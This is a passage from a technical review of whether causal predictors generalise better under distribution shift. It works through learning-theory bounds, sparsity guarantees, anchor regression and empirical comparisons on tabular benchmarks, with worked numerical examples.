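The first two parts of the comparison hold for any subset of H_A, causal or not. For a finite class of N rules, a standard sampling allowance is √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2m)), where m is the number of training examples and 1 − δ is the confidence level. Ten yes-or-no features allow 2¹⁰²⁴ rules, while three allow only 256. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the allowance is 18.9 percentage points for all ten features and 2.1 points for any three, whether they are the label's three parents or drawn at random.

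The distance can even be smaller for models based on features that have nothing to do with the label. If the target differs from the source only in how many people smoke, the distance is positive for models based on smoking and zero for models based on an unrelated feature whose distribution is unchanged.

Constant predictors have the smallest sampling allowance and distance. In the same example, the class that contains only "always 0" and "always 1" has a sampling allowance of 1.4 points. Its distance is always zero, because the two rules disagree on every input in both distributions. Yet if the share of 1s among the labels falls from 50% to 10%, the error of "always 1" rises from 50% to 90%. The bound accounts for this 40-point rise only through the joint error, λ, which is large because neither constant does well on both distributions.

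So a small class is useful only if it contains a model that works well on both distributions. Causal knowledge can help a user find such a class, which is valuable because λ is the term that cannot be estimated from unlabelled data. But the theorem compares H_C with a class that contains the same good model, so both classes have this benefit.

As with the parity rule, one model can have different bounds in different classes, and this also affects the comparison with causal models. Suppose that smoking alone determines the disease, that the share of smokers is the same in source and target, and that half the source X-rays carry a printed mark but no target X-ray does. A learner that uses both smoking and the mark and a learner restricted to smoking both find the rule "predict disease for smokers". Their predictions are identical, but the distance is 0.5 for the first class and 0 for the second,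 so a smaller bound does not imply a smaller error.

### Noisy labels

When the parents do not determine the label, even f makes errors, and the causal bound can be the higher of the two. To see this, take the two-reference bound of Mansour and colleagues, subtract the source error, and apply the triangle inequality once more. The result is

ε_T(h) − ε_S(h) ≤ disc(S, T) + ε_S(h_S*, h_T*) + ε_S(h_S*) + ε_T(h_T*)

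where h_S* and h_T* are the best models in the class for the source and the target. The last two terms are the errors of those models. Noise keeps them above zero, and a class with more features can often make them smaller.

Suppose half the people in the source smoke. The disease affects 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, and 98% of people with the disease cough, compared with 2% of healthy people. Let each class contain every rule that its features allow. The best causal rule predicts disease for smokers and has an error of 20%. The best rule that uses both smoking and coughing predicts disease for people who cough and has an error of 2%.

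In one possible target distribution, a tobacco tax cuts the share of smokers from 50% to 25%. In another, smoking is unchanged but the link between illness and coughing is reversed, so that 2% of ill people cough and 98% of healthy people do. The second is artificial, but both satisfy every assumption about the distributions.

| Target | Class | Distance | Disagreement of best models | Errors of best models | Bound on gap | True gap |
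|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer smokers | Causal | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Fewer smokers | All features | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Coughing reversed | Causal | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Coughing reversed | All features | 0.58 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.62 | 0.96 |

With the tobacco tax, the causal bound is more than twice as high as the all-features bound. The all-features model also has a much lower error on that target, 2% compared with 20% for the causal model. Accordingly, for noisy labels, Tople and colleagues limit their claim to the worst target distribution. The claim holds in this example, because the causal bound peaks at 0.90, when everyone smokes or nobody does, while the all-features bound reaches at least 1.62.

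Part of that 1.62 again comes from the choice of reference models. With f as the only reference, the all-features bound for reversed coughing falls to 0.98, close to the true gap of 0.96. This is still above 0.90, so the worst-case ordering holds, but by a much smaller margin.

A user who knows something about the target may care little about the worst case. A hospital that expects a change in smoking habits but no change in how the disease causes coughing would give up a lot of accuracy by guarding against a reversal it considers impossible.

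Average noise can also differ between the source and the target even when P(Y | X_C) is unchanged. The noise stays the same at each value of the parents, but its average depends on how often each value occurs. In the earlier example of old and young patients, the model's error rises from 2.8% to 6% as the share of old people grows, even if the model is the best predictor from age. Replacing source noise with target noise in the bound therefore requires a further condition, such as an unchanged distribution of the parents.

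At one point the appendix proof treats the label y as a model in the class. This is valid if the labels are deterministic and f is in the class, but it can fail when the labels are noisy, as the same example shows. A class that contains only the best predictor from age has a discrepancy of zero, because there is no second model to compare it with, but the shift gap is 3.2 points.

### Squared error

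Tople and colleagues give L2 loss as an example of a loss that satisfies the triangle inequality. Mansour and colleagues define the L_q loss as |y − y′|^q, so their L2 loss is squared error, which violates the inequality. The noisy case therefore needs a different proof, but the bound still holds in the deterministic case, because the error of h is then exactly its average squared difference from f, and the discrepancy limits how much that difference can change.

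For causal models such a proof exists, and it makes better use of the causal assumption than the comparison of class sizes does. Let f(X_C) be the average label given the parents, and expand the squared error:

(h − y)² = (h − f)² + (f − y)² + 2(h − f)(f − y)

If h uses only the parents, the last term averages to zero in both distributions, because f − y averages to zero at every value of the parents. This gives

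ε_T(h) − ε_S(h) ≤ disc_C(S, T) + V_T − V_S

where disc_C is the discrepancy for causal models and V is the average variance of the label given its parents. If the variance is the same at every value of the parents, V_T and V_S cancel and only the distance remains.

In the smoking example, suppose the models predict probabilities between 0 and 1. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both smokers and non-smokers, so V does not change. The bound on the gap in squared error is 0.25 for the tobacco tax and 0 for reversed coughing.

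The argument fails for a model that uses coughing, because h − f is correlated with f − y, and that correlation can differ in the target distribution. Adding f to the class as a reference does not remove the problem. For squared error, restricting the features therefore controls a term that choosing a smaller class alone would not. Any set of features works, not only the parents, if the average label given those features is the same function in both distributions and the class contains that function.

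### Worst-case error instead of a worst-case bound

Comparing upper bounds does not show which model has the lower worst-case error. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) prove a result about the error itself in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. They assume that the label is a linear function of some subset of features plus independent noise, and that this relation is the same in every training distribution and in the target. Linear regression on those features then minimises the largest squared error over all targets that keep the relation.

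We can build a hard target for every competing model by taking any target, keeping the joint distribution of the label and the invariant features, and making the remaining features uninformative about the label once the invariant ones are known. No model can beat the regression on the invariant features on this new target, and the regression's error is the same as on the original. Every competitor's worst-case error is therefore at least as high as the regression's. The same reasoning works for 0–1 loss in the smoking example. Reversing the coughing pattern raises the coughing rule's error to 98%, while the smoking rule's error stays at 20% in every target that preserves the relation between smoking and the disease.

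This guarantee depends on the size of the set of possible targets. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues allow the other features to change in almost any way, so the opponent has many targets to choose from. They acknowledge that we cannot use training data to test whether the relation still holds in the target, but they believe nothing useful can be proved without some assumption of this kind.

They also compare average errors in a model where one extra feature is an effect of the label, and the strength of that effect varies randomly between distributions. If the strength averages zero, regression on the invariant features has a lower average error in new distributions than regression on all features of the pooled training data. If the average is not zero, regression on the invariant features still has the lower average error once the strength varies enough. If the strength is stable, ignoring the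 extra feature discards information about the label.

*Causally Constrained Data Synthesis for Private Data Release* (2021) gives another worst-case argument, this one about individual inputs. Even if an all-features model has a lower loss than the causal model on some input, changing the non-causal features can raise the all-features model's loss without affecting the causal model's. For finite samples, the proof also assumes that the non-causal features contribute enough to the all-features model to change its loss. Without such an assumption, the causal model might have no strict advantage, because an all-features learner might ignore those features and learn the causal model.

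### What the experiments measured

Tople and colleagues tested their privacy claims on four datasets generated from Bayesian networks, which are causal graphs with a probability table for each variable, and on coloured images of handwritten digits. They mainly measured how often the membership inference attacks described earlier succeeded. They did not calculate the two sides of the bound, so the results do not show how tight it is or whether its ordering predicts target error.

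A small gap does not guarantee privacy either. Mahajan and colleagues trained several methods on images of digits and clothing rotated by 15 to 75 degrees, and tested them on images at 0 and 90 degrees. All the methods fitted the training data about equally well, so higher test accuracy meant a smaller gap. One method, invariant risk minimisation, looks for features on which a single predictor is best in every training distribution. Another matches random images of the same class across rotations. It had higher test accuracy than invariant risk minimisation but was also more vulnerable to attack.

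The chest X-ray results showed a mismatch in the other direction. When the test images came from one hospital dataset, one method had a larger gap than another but a similar attack success rate.

Attack success was more closely related to another measure, the distance between a model's internal representations of the same object at different angles. Models that placed these images close together seemed to have learned more about the object's shape and less about its rotation. The method with the best results on all measures used the true pairs of matching images during training, but such pairs are rarely available outside constructed datasets. The X-ray data had none, so Mahajan and colleagues could not check whether the same explanation applied there.

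The attack used a model's loss to separate training images from images in the test distribution, so it could succeed partly by detecting the change in distribution, even if it revealed little about any individual image. Such an attack is a poor substitute for measuring target error.

### Few features instead of causal features

If much of the causal advantage comes from using fewer features, a similar guarantee should be possible without a causal graph. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* proves one. A rule is *k-sparse* if it depends on at most k of the n available features. Suppose the true labelling rule f is k-sparse and applies in both the source and target distributions. Then, given enough training examples, with high probability every k-sparse rule h in the class that fits them perfectly has error at most ε on any target where the features used by h or f have the same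 joint distribution as in the source. All other features may change arbitrarily.

The number of examples required is roughly proportional to

(d + k log n)/ε

where d is the VC dimension of the rules for a fixed set of k features. The term k log n is the cost of not knowing which features matter. For linear rules on three features, d is 4. Searching for the right three among 711 gives a class whose VC dimension is at most about 213, compared with 712 for linear rules on all the features. A user who already knew the three parents of the label would avoid the search and keep the VC dimension at 4.

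The proof starts from the fact that whether h and f disagree depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in the source and target, h and f disagree at the same rate in both, so the bound that ordinary learning theory gives for the source also holds for the target.

The sparse guarantee covers cases where the discrepancy is too large to be useful. Suppose the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph of a cat or dog and yellow in every test photograph. A class that contains a rule based on that pixel has the largest possible discrepancy. The guarantee still applies if neither the learned rule nor the true rule uses the pixel. The training and test distributions share no complete image, so Theorem 1 of Tople and colleagues does not cover this case.

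Even with the right features for f, h can fail on the test distribution because it may use other features. For example, a rule that labels cats and dogs correctly when the pixel is red but swaps them when it is yellow would fit the training data perfectly and get every test image wrong. Sparsity makes such mistakes less likely by limiting the number of extra features, but it does not rule them out. If f uses one feature and k is 2, h can still be the swapping rule.

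Two extensions relax the conditions:

- The relevant features need only overlap sufficiently. If any event with a target probability of at least ε is at least r times as likely in the source as in the target, the required number of examples rises by a factor of about 1/r.
- The labels may be noisy or follow different rules. The target error is then at most (opt + λ)/r + ε, where opt is the lowest source error in the class. With opt at 2%, λ at 4% and r at 0.5, this is 12% plus ε.

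None of these results requires the features to be causes. A laboratory result that always matches the disease could be the single relevant feature, even though it is an effect of the disease. But the guarantee without λ requires the same labelling rule to hold in the target. If another laboratory used a different threshold, the rule would change and the guarantee would no longer apply. In the extension, λ would become large instead. Causal knowledge can give a reason to expect a labelling rule to persist, while sparsity limits how many features have to be similar.

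The accompanying experiment used 2024 census survey data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. It trained a logistic regression on data from California, with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, and tested it on data from Texas. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for people above and below the threshold.

| Non-zero coefficients, of 711 | California, held-out | Texas |
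|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

As the number of coefficients rose beyond about 100, accuracy in California barely changed, but accuracy in Texas fell by more than nine points. The California data alone would have given little reason to prefer the sparser model. The models with 8 and 102 coefficients both had a gap of less than one point, but the 8-coefficient model was five points less accurate in Texas.

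The penalty selected features for prediction without using a causal graph, so the experiment shows that sparsity can help a learner that has no information about which features are causes. The experiment does not test the theorem's conditions, because it compared features one at a time between the states, whereas the theorem concerns their joint distribution, and because nobody knows which features the true rule uses. The data coding may also have contributed to the fall. Categories that existed only in California became zero for everyone in Texas, and the densest models had the most coefficients available for these categories, which were useless in Texas.

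## How large a shift must be before the causal model wins

For noisy labels, the theorem of Tople and colleagues compares causal and all-features models only in the worst case. A user who expects a moderate shift needs to know how large it must be before the causal model makes fewer mistakes, and whether the bound gives that size correctly. An example with two yes-or-no features is small enough that we can calculate every term in the bound and compare the result with the true error.

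### A parent, a label and a child

- X₁ is a fair coin.
- The label Y copies X₁, but takes the opposite value with probability 0.25.
- X₂ copies Y, but takes the opposite value with probability 0.1 in the source and t in the target.

X₁ could be a risk factor for a disease and X₂ a test result, with t as the test's error rate at a new hospital. The best causal model uses X₁ as its prediction and is wrong 25% of the time in both distributions. The best all-features model for the source uses X₂, because X₂ is right in three out of four source cases where the two features disagree. Its error is 10% in the source and t in the target, so it is better than the causal model until t reaches 25%.

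The causal class contains four rules: predict X₁, predict its opposite, always predict 0, and always predict 1. The distribution of X₁ does not change, so any two of these rules disagree equally often in source and target, and the discrepancy is 0. When the rules can use both features, the region whose probability changes most is where X₁ and X₂ differ. Its probability is 0.25 + 0.5t in the target and 0.30 in the source, so the discrepancy is 0.5(t − 0.1).

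The joint error λ is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the causal class. For the all-features class, the rule that predicts X₂ gives λ = 0.1 + t when t is at most 0.4. For larger t, the rule that predicts X₁ has the smaller sum of errors, so λ stays at 0.5.

| For t between 0.1 and 0.4 | Causal model | All-features model |
|---|---|---|
| Source error | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Discrepancy | 0 | 0.5(t − 0.1) |
| Joint error λ | 0.50 | 0.1 + t |
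| Bound on target error | 0.75 | 0.15 + 1.5t |
| True target error | 0.25 | t |

The bounds on target error cross at t = 0.40, but the true errors cross at 0.25. For any t between these values, a user who chooses the model with the lower bound gets the worse model.

The bound still favours the all-features model at some shifts where the causal model has lower error, because λ adds twice the label noise to the source error. With no shift, this turns the all-features model's true advantage of 0.15 into an advantage of 0.45 in the bounds. As t grows, the all-features model's true error rises by the same amount, and its bound rises 1.5 times as fast. The true advantage is therefore gone once t has increased by 0.15, but the advantage in the bounds lasts until t has increased by 0.30.

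Tople and colleagues bound the gap instead of the target error. With unlimited training data, the general bound in their appendix is the discrepancy plus the errors of the best source model on both distributions. That gives 0.5 for the causal class and 0.05 + 1.5t for the all-features class, so the two cross at t = 0.30. This is closer to the true crossing of 0.25, but only because the gap leaves out source error, which is part of the all-features model's advantage. The bound is a less accurate guide to the gap itself. The causal model's true gap is 0 and the other model's is t − 0.1, so the causal model has the smaller gap once t exceeds 0.1.

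In the table below, each cell gives the causal model's figure first and the all-features model's second.

| t | True target error | Bound on gap | Bound on target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.35 | 0.75 / 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 / 0.30 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 1.40 | 0.75 / 1.00 |

At t = 0.2, the gap bounds and the error bounds both favour the all-features model, which is better. At t = 0.3, the causal model is better, but the gap bounds are tied and the error bounds still favour the all-features model. At t = 0.9, both kinds of bound correctly favour the causal model. For t above 0.4, the all-features error bound is 0.55 + 0.5t, which equals 1 at t = 0.9, so it is vacuous there.

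The version of the gap bound with a separate best model for each distribution does better here and orders the models correctly on both sides of t = 0.25. At that point, its value for the all-features class jumps from 0.425 to 0.725, crossing the causal figure of 0.5, because the best target model changes from X₂ to X₁. But users can calculate this version only if they already know which model is best in the target, in which case they don't need a bound.

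Other noise levels give the same pattern. Let the causal model's error be a, and let X₂ be wrong at a rate s in the source, with s < a < ½. The true errors cross at t = a, and the appendix's gap bounds cross at

t = a(1 − s)/(1 − a)

which is always larger. For a = 0.05 and s = 0.01 the crossing is at 0.052, so the delay hardly matters. For a = 0.4 and s = 0.1 it is at 0.60 instead of 0.40. The bounds on target error also cross too late, or never. The comparison is thus most reliable when the parents nearly determine the label.

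A user who knows the graph and that only the link from Y to X₂ has changed can do much better without the bound. X₁ and X₂ differ on a fraction 0.25 + 0.5t of target inputs, which the user can measure from unlabelled data. If they differ on 40% of inputs, then t is 0.3 and the causal model's error is five percentage points lower.

### Why the worst case favours causal coefficients

If t could be anything from 0 to 1, the causal rule would have the lower worst-case error, as it did with reversed coughing. But suppose there is a 90% chance that nothing changes and a 10% chance that t rises to 0.9. The expected error of the all-features rule is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, which is still better than the causal rule on average.

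*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) states a worst-case result similar to that of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, for linear models and every possible intervention on the features. The *causal coefficients*, which give how much the label changes when someone changes each feature from outside, have a *minimax* property: they minimise the largest expected squared error across these interventions.

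When interventions can be arbitrarily large, only the causal coefficients have a finite worst-case error. Suppose a feature's causal coefficient is 1 and a model uses 1.1. An intervention that sets the feature to x puts the model's prediction off by an extra 0.1x, which adds 0.01x² to the expected squared error. This added error grows without limit as x grows, and the same happens with any other incorrect coefficient, however close it is to the right one.

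This argument also shows why the result can be a poor guide to mild shifts. A model with a coefficient of 1.1 and a model with a coefficient of 50 have the same infinite worst case, so the criterion ranks them equally. At x = 2, the first model's extra error is only 0.04, and using the features' correlation with unobserved causes may have reduced its error by more than that. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, state the result as an upper limit: on any target in the permitted set, the causal model's error is at most the minimax value. They point out that under mild interventions the lowest achievable error can be much smaller.

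The result also requires the label mechanism to stay the same. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) lists this as a condition and also requires that the change of environment not act directly on the label.

### A linear example with a hidden confounder

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the cost of protecting against unlimited shifts with one feature X and a hidden confounder H:

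- X = A + H + noise
- Y = X + 2H + noise

In the training data, A is +1 or −1 with equal probability and represents two environments, such as two experimental batches. H and both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1. In the target, a fixed shift t replaces A.

Intervening to raise X by one unit raises Y by one unit, so the causal coefficient is 1. Least squares gives 5/3, because H tends to be high when X is high, and H also raises Y. Both methods use the same feature, a parent of the label, and differ only in the coefficient they give it. The theorem of Tople and colleagues does not cover this example, because the confounder H makes the distribution of Y given X depend on t.

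For a coefficient b, the expected squared error in the target is

(1 − b)²t² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1

The causal coefficient, b = 1, has an error of 5 for every t. The least-squares coefficient, b = 5/3, has an error of 29/9 + 4t²/9, which is about 3.2 at t = 0 and reaches 5 at t = 2. The causal coefficient therefore has lower error only when the shift is more than twice as large as the shifts in the training data.

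### Anchor regression

A user who expects shifts of limited size can choose a coefficient between the two. Anchor regression, the method that Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose, does this with an *anchor*, a variable that records a source of variation from outside the system, such as the hospital or the year. For data from several environments, it chooses b to minimise

Σ w_e · Var_e(Y − X·b) + γ · Σ w_e · (mean_e(Y − X·b))²

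Here w_e is the share of the training data from environment e. The residual, Y − X·b, is the part of the label that the prediction misses. The first sum measures how much the residuals vary within environments, and the second measures how far their average in each environment is from zero. A model that predicts too high at one hospital and too low at another has a large second sum, and γ sets the penalty for it.

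With γ = 1, the two sums add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is least squares. With γ = 0, it ignores differences between the environments' averages. As γ grows without limit, it approaches *two-stage least squares*, which uses only the variation in X and Y that comes from the anchor. Two-stage least squares recovers the causal coefficients if the anchor affects the label only through the features and there are enough anchors to determine every coefficient.

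The parameter γ also determines how large a shift the objective covers. In a linear model, a shift changes an environment's average residual in proportion to the shift's size and doesn't change the variance. Making the shift √γ times as large multiplies the squared average by γ. The objective therefore equals the worst expected squared error over shifts in the same directions as those in the training data, up to √γ times their typical size. In the example, γ = 5 covers every t up to √5, or about 2.24.

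| Shift t | Least squares (b ≈ 1.67) | Anchor regression, γ = 5 (b ≈ 1.29) | Causal coefficient (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

For general γ, the anchor coefficient in this example is 1 + 2/(2 + γ), and it beats the causal coefficient for all shifts smaller than √(2γ + 2). With γ = 5, that limit is about 3.5. If the user knows the shift t in advance, the best choice is γ = t², which gives an error of 5 − 4/(t² + 2). This is below the causal coefficient's error of 5 for every finite t, so the causal coefficient is never the best choice for a shift of known size. At t = 10, however, the error is 4.96, so the difference is negligible.

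The formula predates its use for distribution shift. According to *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020), an equivalent family called K-class estimators dates from the 1950s, when the main aim was to reduce the large variance of two-stage least squares. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) stresses that anchor regression has a different aim from estimating causal effects. The method can be used even with fewer anchors than features, when the causal coefficients cannot be identified from the data.

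If the anchor also acts directly on the label or on a hidden confounder, the limit for large γ no longer gives the causal coefficients, but the guarantee against shifts of the same kind still holds. The guarantee does not cover shifts in directions in which the training environments never differed. For example, if the training hospitals differ in their patients' ages but all use the same scanner, no value of γ protects against a new scanner whose effect on the images is unlike that of age.

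### Choosing the strength of protection

We can choose γ without specifying a shift size by deciding what share of environments to protect. If the features, label and anchor follow a joint normal distribution, anchor regression minimises a quantile of the expected squared error across values of the anchor. For the 95% quantile, Rothenhäusler and colleagues' formula gives γ ≈ 3.84. This assumes future environments come from the same population as the training ones, which may be reasonable for next month's batches but much less so for a hospital on another continent.

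In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) tried the method on 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China. They used the database as the anchor and extended the method to boosted decision trees, for which the linear guarantee does not hold. A γ above 1 could reduce the tree model's squared error in predicting creatinine, a marker of kidney function, 24 hours ahead by around 1% for four of the target databases. The reduction was around 3% for a Chinese children's hospital, whose patients differed most from the mainly adult training data.

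To judge whether such small percentages matter, they calculated how many local patients a model trained only on target data would need to reach the same error. For several databases, a good choice of γ roughly doubled that number. The method gave its largest percentage gain at the children's hospital, but the external model was least useful there. Even with anchor regression, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match it.

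These gains also depend on choosing a good γ. Leaving out one training database at a time and testing on it usually led to a value between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues considered reasonable for the similar databases but too small for the most dissimilar ones. Choosing γ from an expected shift size was also difficult, because γ did not purely measure shift size. When they made the ordinary penalty on large coefficients ten times stronger in the linear model, the best γ became about ten times smaller.

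Rare large shifts create another problem, because the penalty averages over environments. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) gives an example in which 90% of the training data have a shift of size 1 in one direction, and 10% have a shift of size 3 in another. The average squared shift is 0.9 in each direction, so γ must be at least 10 to cover the rare shift, whose square is 9. But γ = 10 also protects against shifts of size 3 in the common direction, where no training shift is larger than 1, and this unnecessary protection reduces accuracy.

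Londschien replaces the average in the penalty with the average over the worst fraction α of the data, grouped by environment. When α is 0.1, setting γ to 1 is enough to cover the rare shift in the example. He trained models on about six million New York taxi trips from July 2019, with the pickup zone as the anchor, and tested them on trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering α and γ together reduced the error in the worst tenth of zones while keeping the average error similar. However, the estimate is noisier because fewer environments determine the penalty. If the shifts have an elliptical distribution, such as the normal, ordinary anchor regression with a suitable γ achieves the same expected error with less variance.

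### Shifts that act elsewhere

In the two-feature example, the causal model has the lower error only if the link from Y to X₂ changes enough. As with the tobacco tax, changing the share of people with X₁ = 1 doesn't change either model's error. If Y becomes a less reliable copy of X₁, differing from it with probability 0.4, the causal model's error rises to 40%, while the all-features model's error stays at 10%. An effect of the label can still predict the label well after the label's causes change, or after the way they influence the label changes.

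Nastl and Hardt found a similar pattern in a synthetic experiment they ran alongside their tests on 16 real tasks. They generated data from a causal graph with noise of standard deviation 1 and random mechanisms, which were either linear with weights between −1 and 1 or based on random neural networks. The task was to predict whether the target variable was above zero. They trained models on 1,000 samples and tested them on 1,000 others, after shifting the target variable, the features or the confounders by 0 to 10 units in steps of 0.1.

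Using all features gave the best accuracy on the shifted data, except when the shift affected only the *anti-causal* features, those that the target variable causes. In that case, using only the causal features gave better accuracy once the shift was strong. Nastl and Hardt's example runs, which use randomly drawn mechanisms, support this pattern, but they give no general threshold that a user could apply to other data.

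A shift in a hidden confounder can make the causal coefficient the worst choice, however large or small the shift is. In the linear example, if the target distribution shifts H by t instead of shifting X, the error is 5 + 4t² for the causal coefficient and (29 + 16t²)/9 for least squares. At t = 2, the errors are 21 and about 10.3. Least squares does better because X rises along with H, and the larger least-squares coefficient accounts for more of the resulting rise in Y. In a separate example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the causal coefficient also did worse than both least squares and anchor regression for every shift in the confounder.

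Sometimes a predictor is stable only if it uses both a cause and an effect of the outcome. In *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) simulated a disease that changes a biomarker, such as a heart recording. A patient characteristic, such as high body mass index, affected both the disease and the biomarker. Only the share of patients with the characteristic changed between source and target.

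In one simulation, 40% of source patients had the characteristic. A model that used only the biomarker did worse than random guessing once more than 80% of target patients had the characteristic, because a high reading suggested disease in patients without it and health in patients with it. A model that used both variables remained as good as one fitted to the target. A causal model would use only the characteristic, and with these probabilities it would predict disease for everyone. It is stable under this shift, but it would be wrong for 20% of patients without the characteristic and 10% of those with it. The corresponding error rates for the model that used both variables are about 11% and under 1%, so that model is better whatever the share of patients with the characteristic.

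The loss in performance depended on more than the size of the shift. In a second simulation, Blaas and colleagues chose probabilities for which the characteristic added little predictive information beyond the biomarker, and the biomarker-only model stayed close to the best possible performance even under strong shifts. In a third, the characteristic was linked to the disease only through a confounder, and that link changed between source and target. Including the characteristic could then make the model less robust.

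## Testing the prediction on real datasets

Anyone with labelled data from several populations can test the practical prediction of the theorem of Tople and colleagues, though few users can check its assumptions. Nastl and Hardt tested it on 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. All the data are tabular, with records in rows and named columns. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark of datasets that divide naturally into groups.

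In each task, the models trained on some groups and were tested on others. For example, the income models trained on most regions of the United States and predicted incomes in New England. The diabetes models trained on white survey respondents and made predictions for respondents of other races. The poverty models trained on citizens and made predictions for non-citizens. The minimax result for causal coefficients concerns the worst possible shift, but nobody chose these shifts to make a particular kind of model fail.

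### Sorting the features

The true causal graph is unknown for data like these, so Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, government sources and the advice of a medical practitioner:

- A *causal* feature almost certainly influences the label, and it is hard to argue that the label influences the feature.
- The *arguably causal* features include all the causal ones. They also include features that the label may influence in return, and features whose influence on the label is plausible but uncertain.
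- An *anti-causal* feature is almost certainly an effect of the label, and it is hard to argue for the reverse.

The diabetes task has 25 features. Four are causal: sex, education, former smoking and marital status. Marital status is included because research links marital stress to the disease. The arguably causal list has 17 features, made up of these four and others such as obesity, diet, exercise and current smoking. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. The six anti-causal features include high blood pressure, heart disease and health insurance, which the cost of treatment encourages people to buy.

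The features on a strict list are probably all causes, but the list leaves out causes as important as obesity. In the two tasks based on intensive-care records, only 5 of 7,491 features counted as causal. The theorem requires every parent of the label, so a list this strict is almost bound to fail its conditions. The wider list probably contains more of the parents but also some effects, so neither list gives exactly the theorem's causal model.

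### Training and selecting the models

Nastl and Hardt used 12 learning methods on eight of the tasks and 23 on the other eight, which had enough training groups for methods that compare groups. The methods ranged from boosted decision trees to neural networks. With three feature lists and 50 settings per method, the main results cover 3 × 8 × 50 × (12 + 23) = 42,000 models.

For each method and feature list, the researchers kept the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out source data, as a user without target labels would have to. They then compared the remaining models on source and target test data, and kept those that no other model beat on both. This second step uses target labels, so the best target accuracy for each list is somewhat optimistic, because a user could not have known which method would achieve it. The advantage applies to all three lists, however.

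### What the models achieved

Models using all features had the best source and target accuracy in all 16 tasks, up to error bars. Neither causal list did significantly better in any task, though the full list may not have been significantly better in every one. The arguably causal list also did at least as well as the strict list in all 16 tasks, up to error bars.

The shift gap was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features alone in seven of the 16 tasks. In 15 tasks, Nastl and Hardt could not distinguish the gaps of the full and arguably causal lists. Causal features had the smaller gap only when predicting deaths in hospital, where the model just predicted the more common label. In seven of the 16 tasks, causal features often predicted little better than this. The order of the bounds was therefore a poor guide to the order of the gaps in these tasks, which is compatible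 with the theorem because it orders only the upper bounds.

Differences in label frequency account for part of the gaps. In the diabetes task, a model that predicts "no diabetes" for everyone has a gap of 4.7 percentage points, because the disease is more common in the target groups. The trained models had gaps of roughly 4 to 5 points, so the choice of features could have made little difference to the gap.

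Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight of the TableShift datasets, with five methods and the same three lists. The table gives average accuracy in percent, first on the source and then on the target.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 81.2 / 69.9 | 84.8 / 76.7 | 85.2 / 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 / 69.7 | 81.9 / 73.8 | 83.6 / 73.3 |
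| Group DRO | 80.9 / 69.6 | 83.8 / 73.5 | 78.4 / 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 67.9 / 61.2 | 68.2 / 63.0 | 71.2 / 64.9 |
| V-REx | 54.4 / 56.6 | 62.3 / 63.5 | 59.7 / 63.1 |

Group DRO minimises the error on the worst training group, and V-REx penalises differences in error between groups. Each figure is an average over five random settings per method, without tuning, which may explain some of the low scores.

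For boosted trees, moving from the strict to the wider list raised target accuracy by 6.8 points, while adding all the remaining features raised it by only 0.3. With three of the five methods, the wider list did slightly better than the full one. Most of the lost accuracy therefore seems to come from leaving out plausible causes. Dropping only the features that are clearly not causes may reduce accuracy very little, though these averages give no reason to expect much gain.

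Nastl and Hardt also tested anti-causal features, which are effects of the label, in the five tasks that had them. On their own, these features did no better than the majority prediction on the source, and in two tasks they did extremely badly on the target. But adding them to the causal features improved target accuracy in all five tasks. A feature can be unreliable alone and still be useful in combination with others, like the biomarker in the simulations of Blaas and colleagues.

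#### One harmful cause

To check whether their results depended on errors in sorting the features, Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time and added single features to the arguably causal list. They also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks. They trained another 460,000 models for these and other tests. The conclusions also held for balanced accuracy.

The one exception was the ASSISTments task, which uses data from an online learning tool to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly on the first attempt. The models trained on data from about 700 schools and made predictions for ten others. Some subsets of the features gave better predictions for the new schools than the full set, and all of those subsets left out the skill the question tested, such as rounding.

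The skill a question requires clearly influences whether a student gets it right, so this exception does not support causal selection. The mix of skills differed considerably between the training schools and the new ones. One possible explanation is that the models had seen too few examples of some skills, but Nastl and Hardt leave the matter open.

### Methods that search for invariance

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) is a way to build a causal predictor without sorting features by hand. It learns a transformation of the features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.

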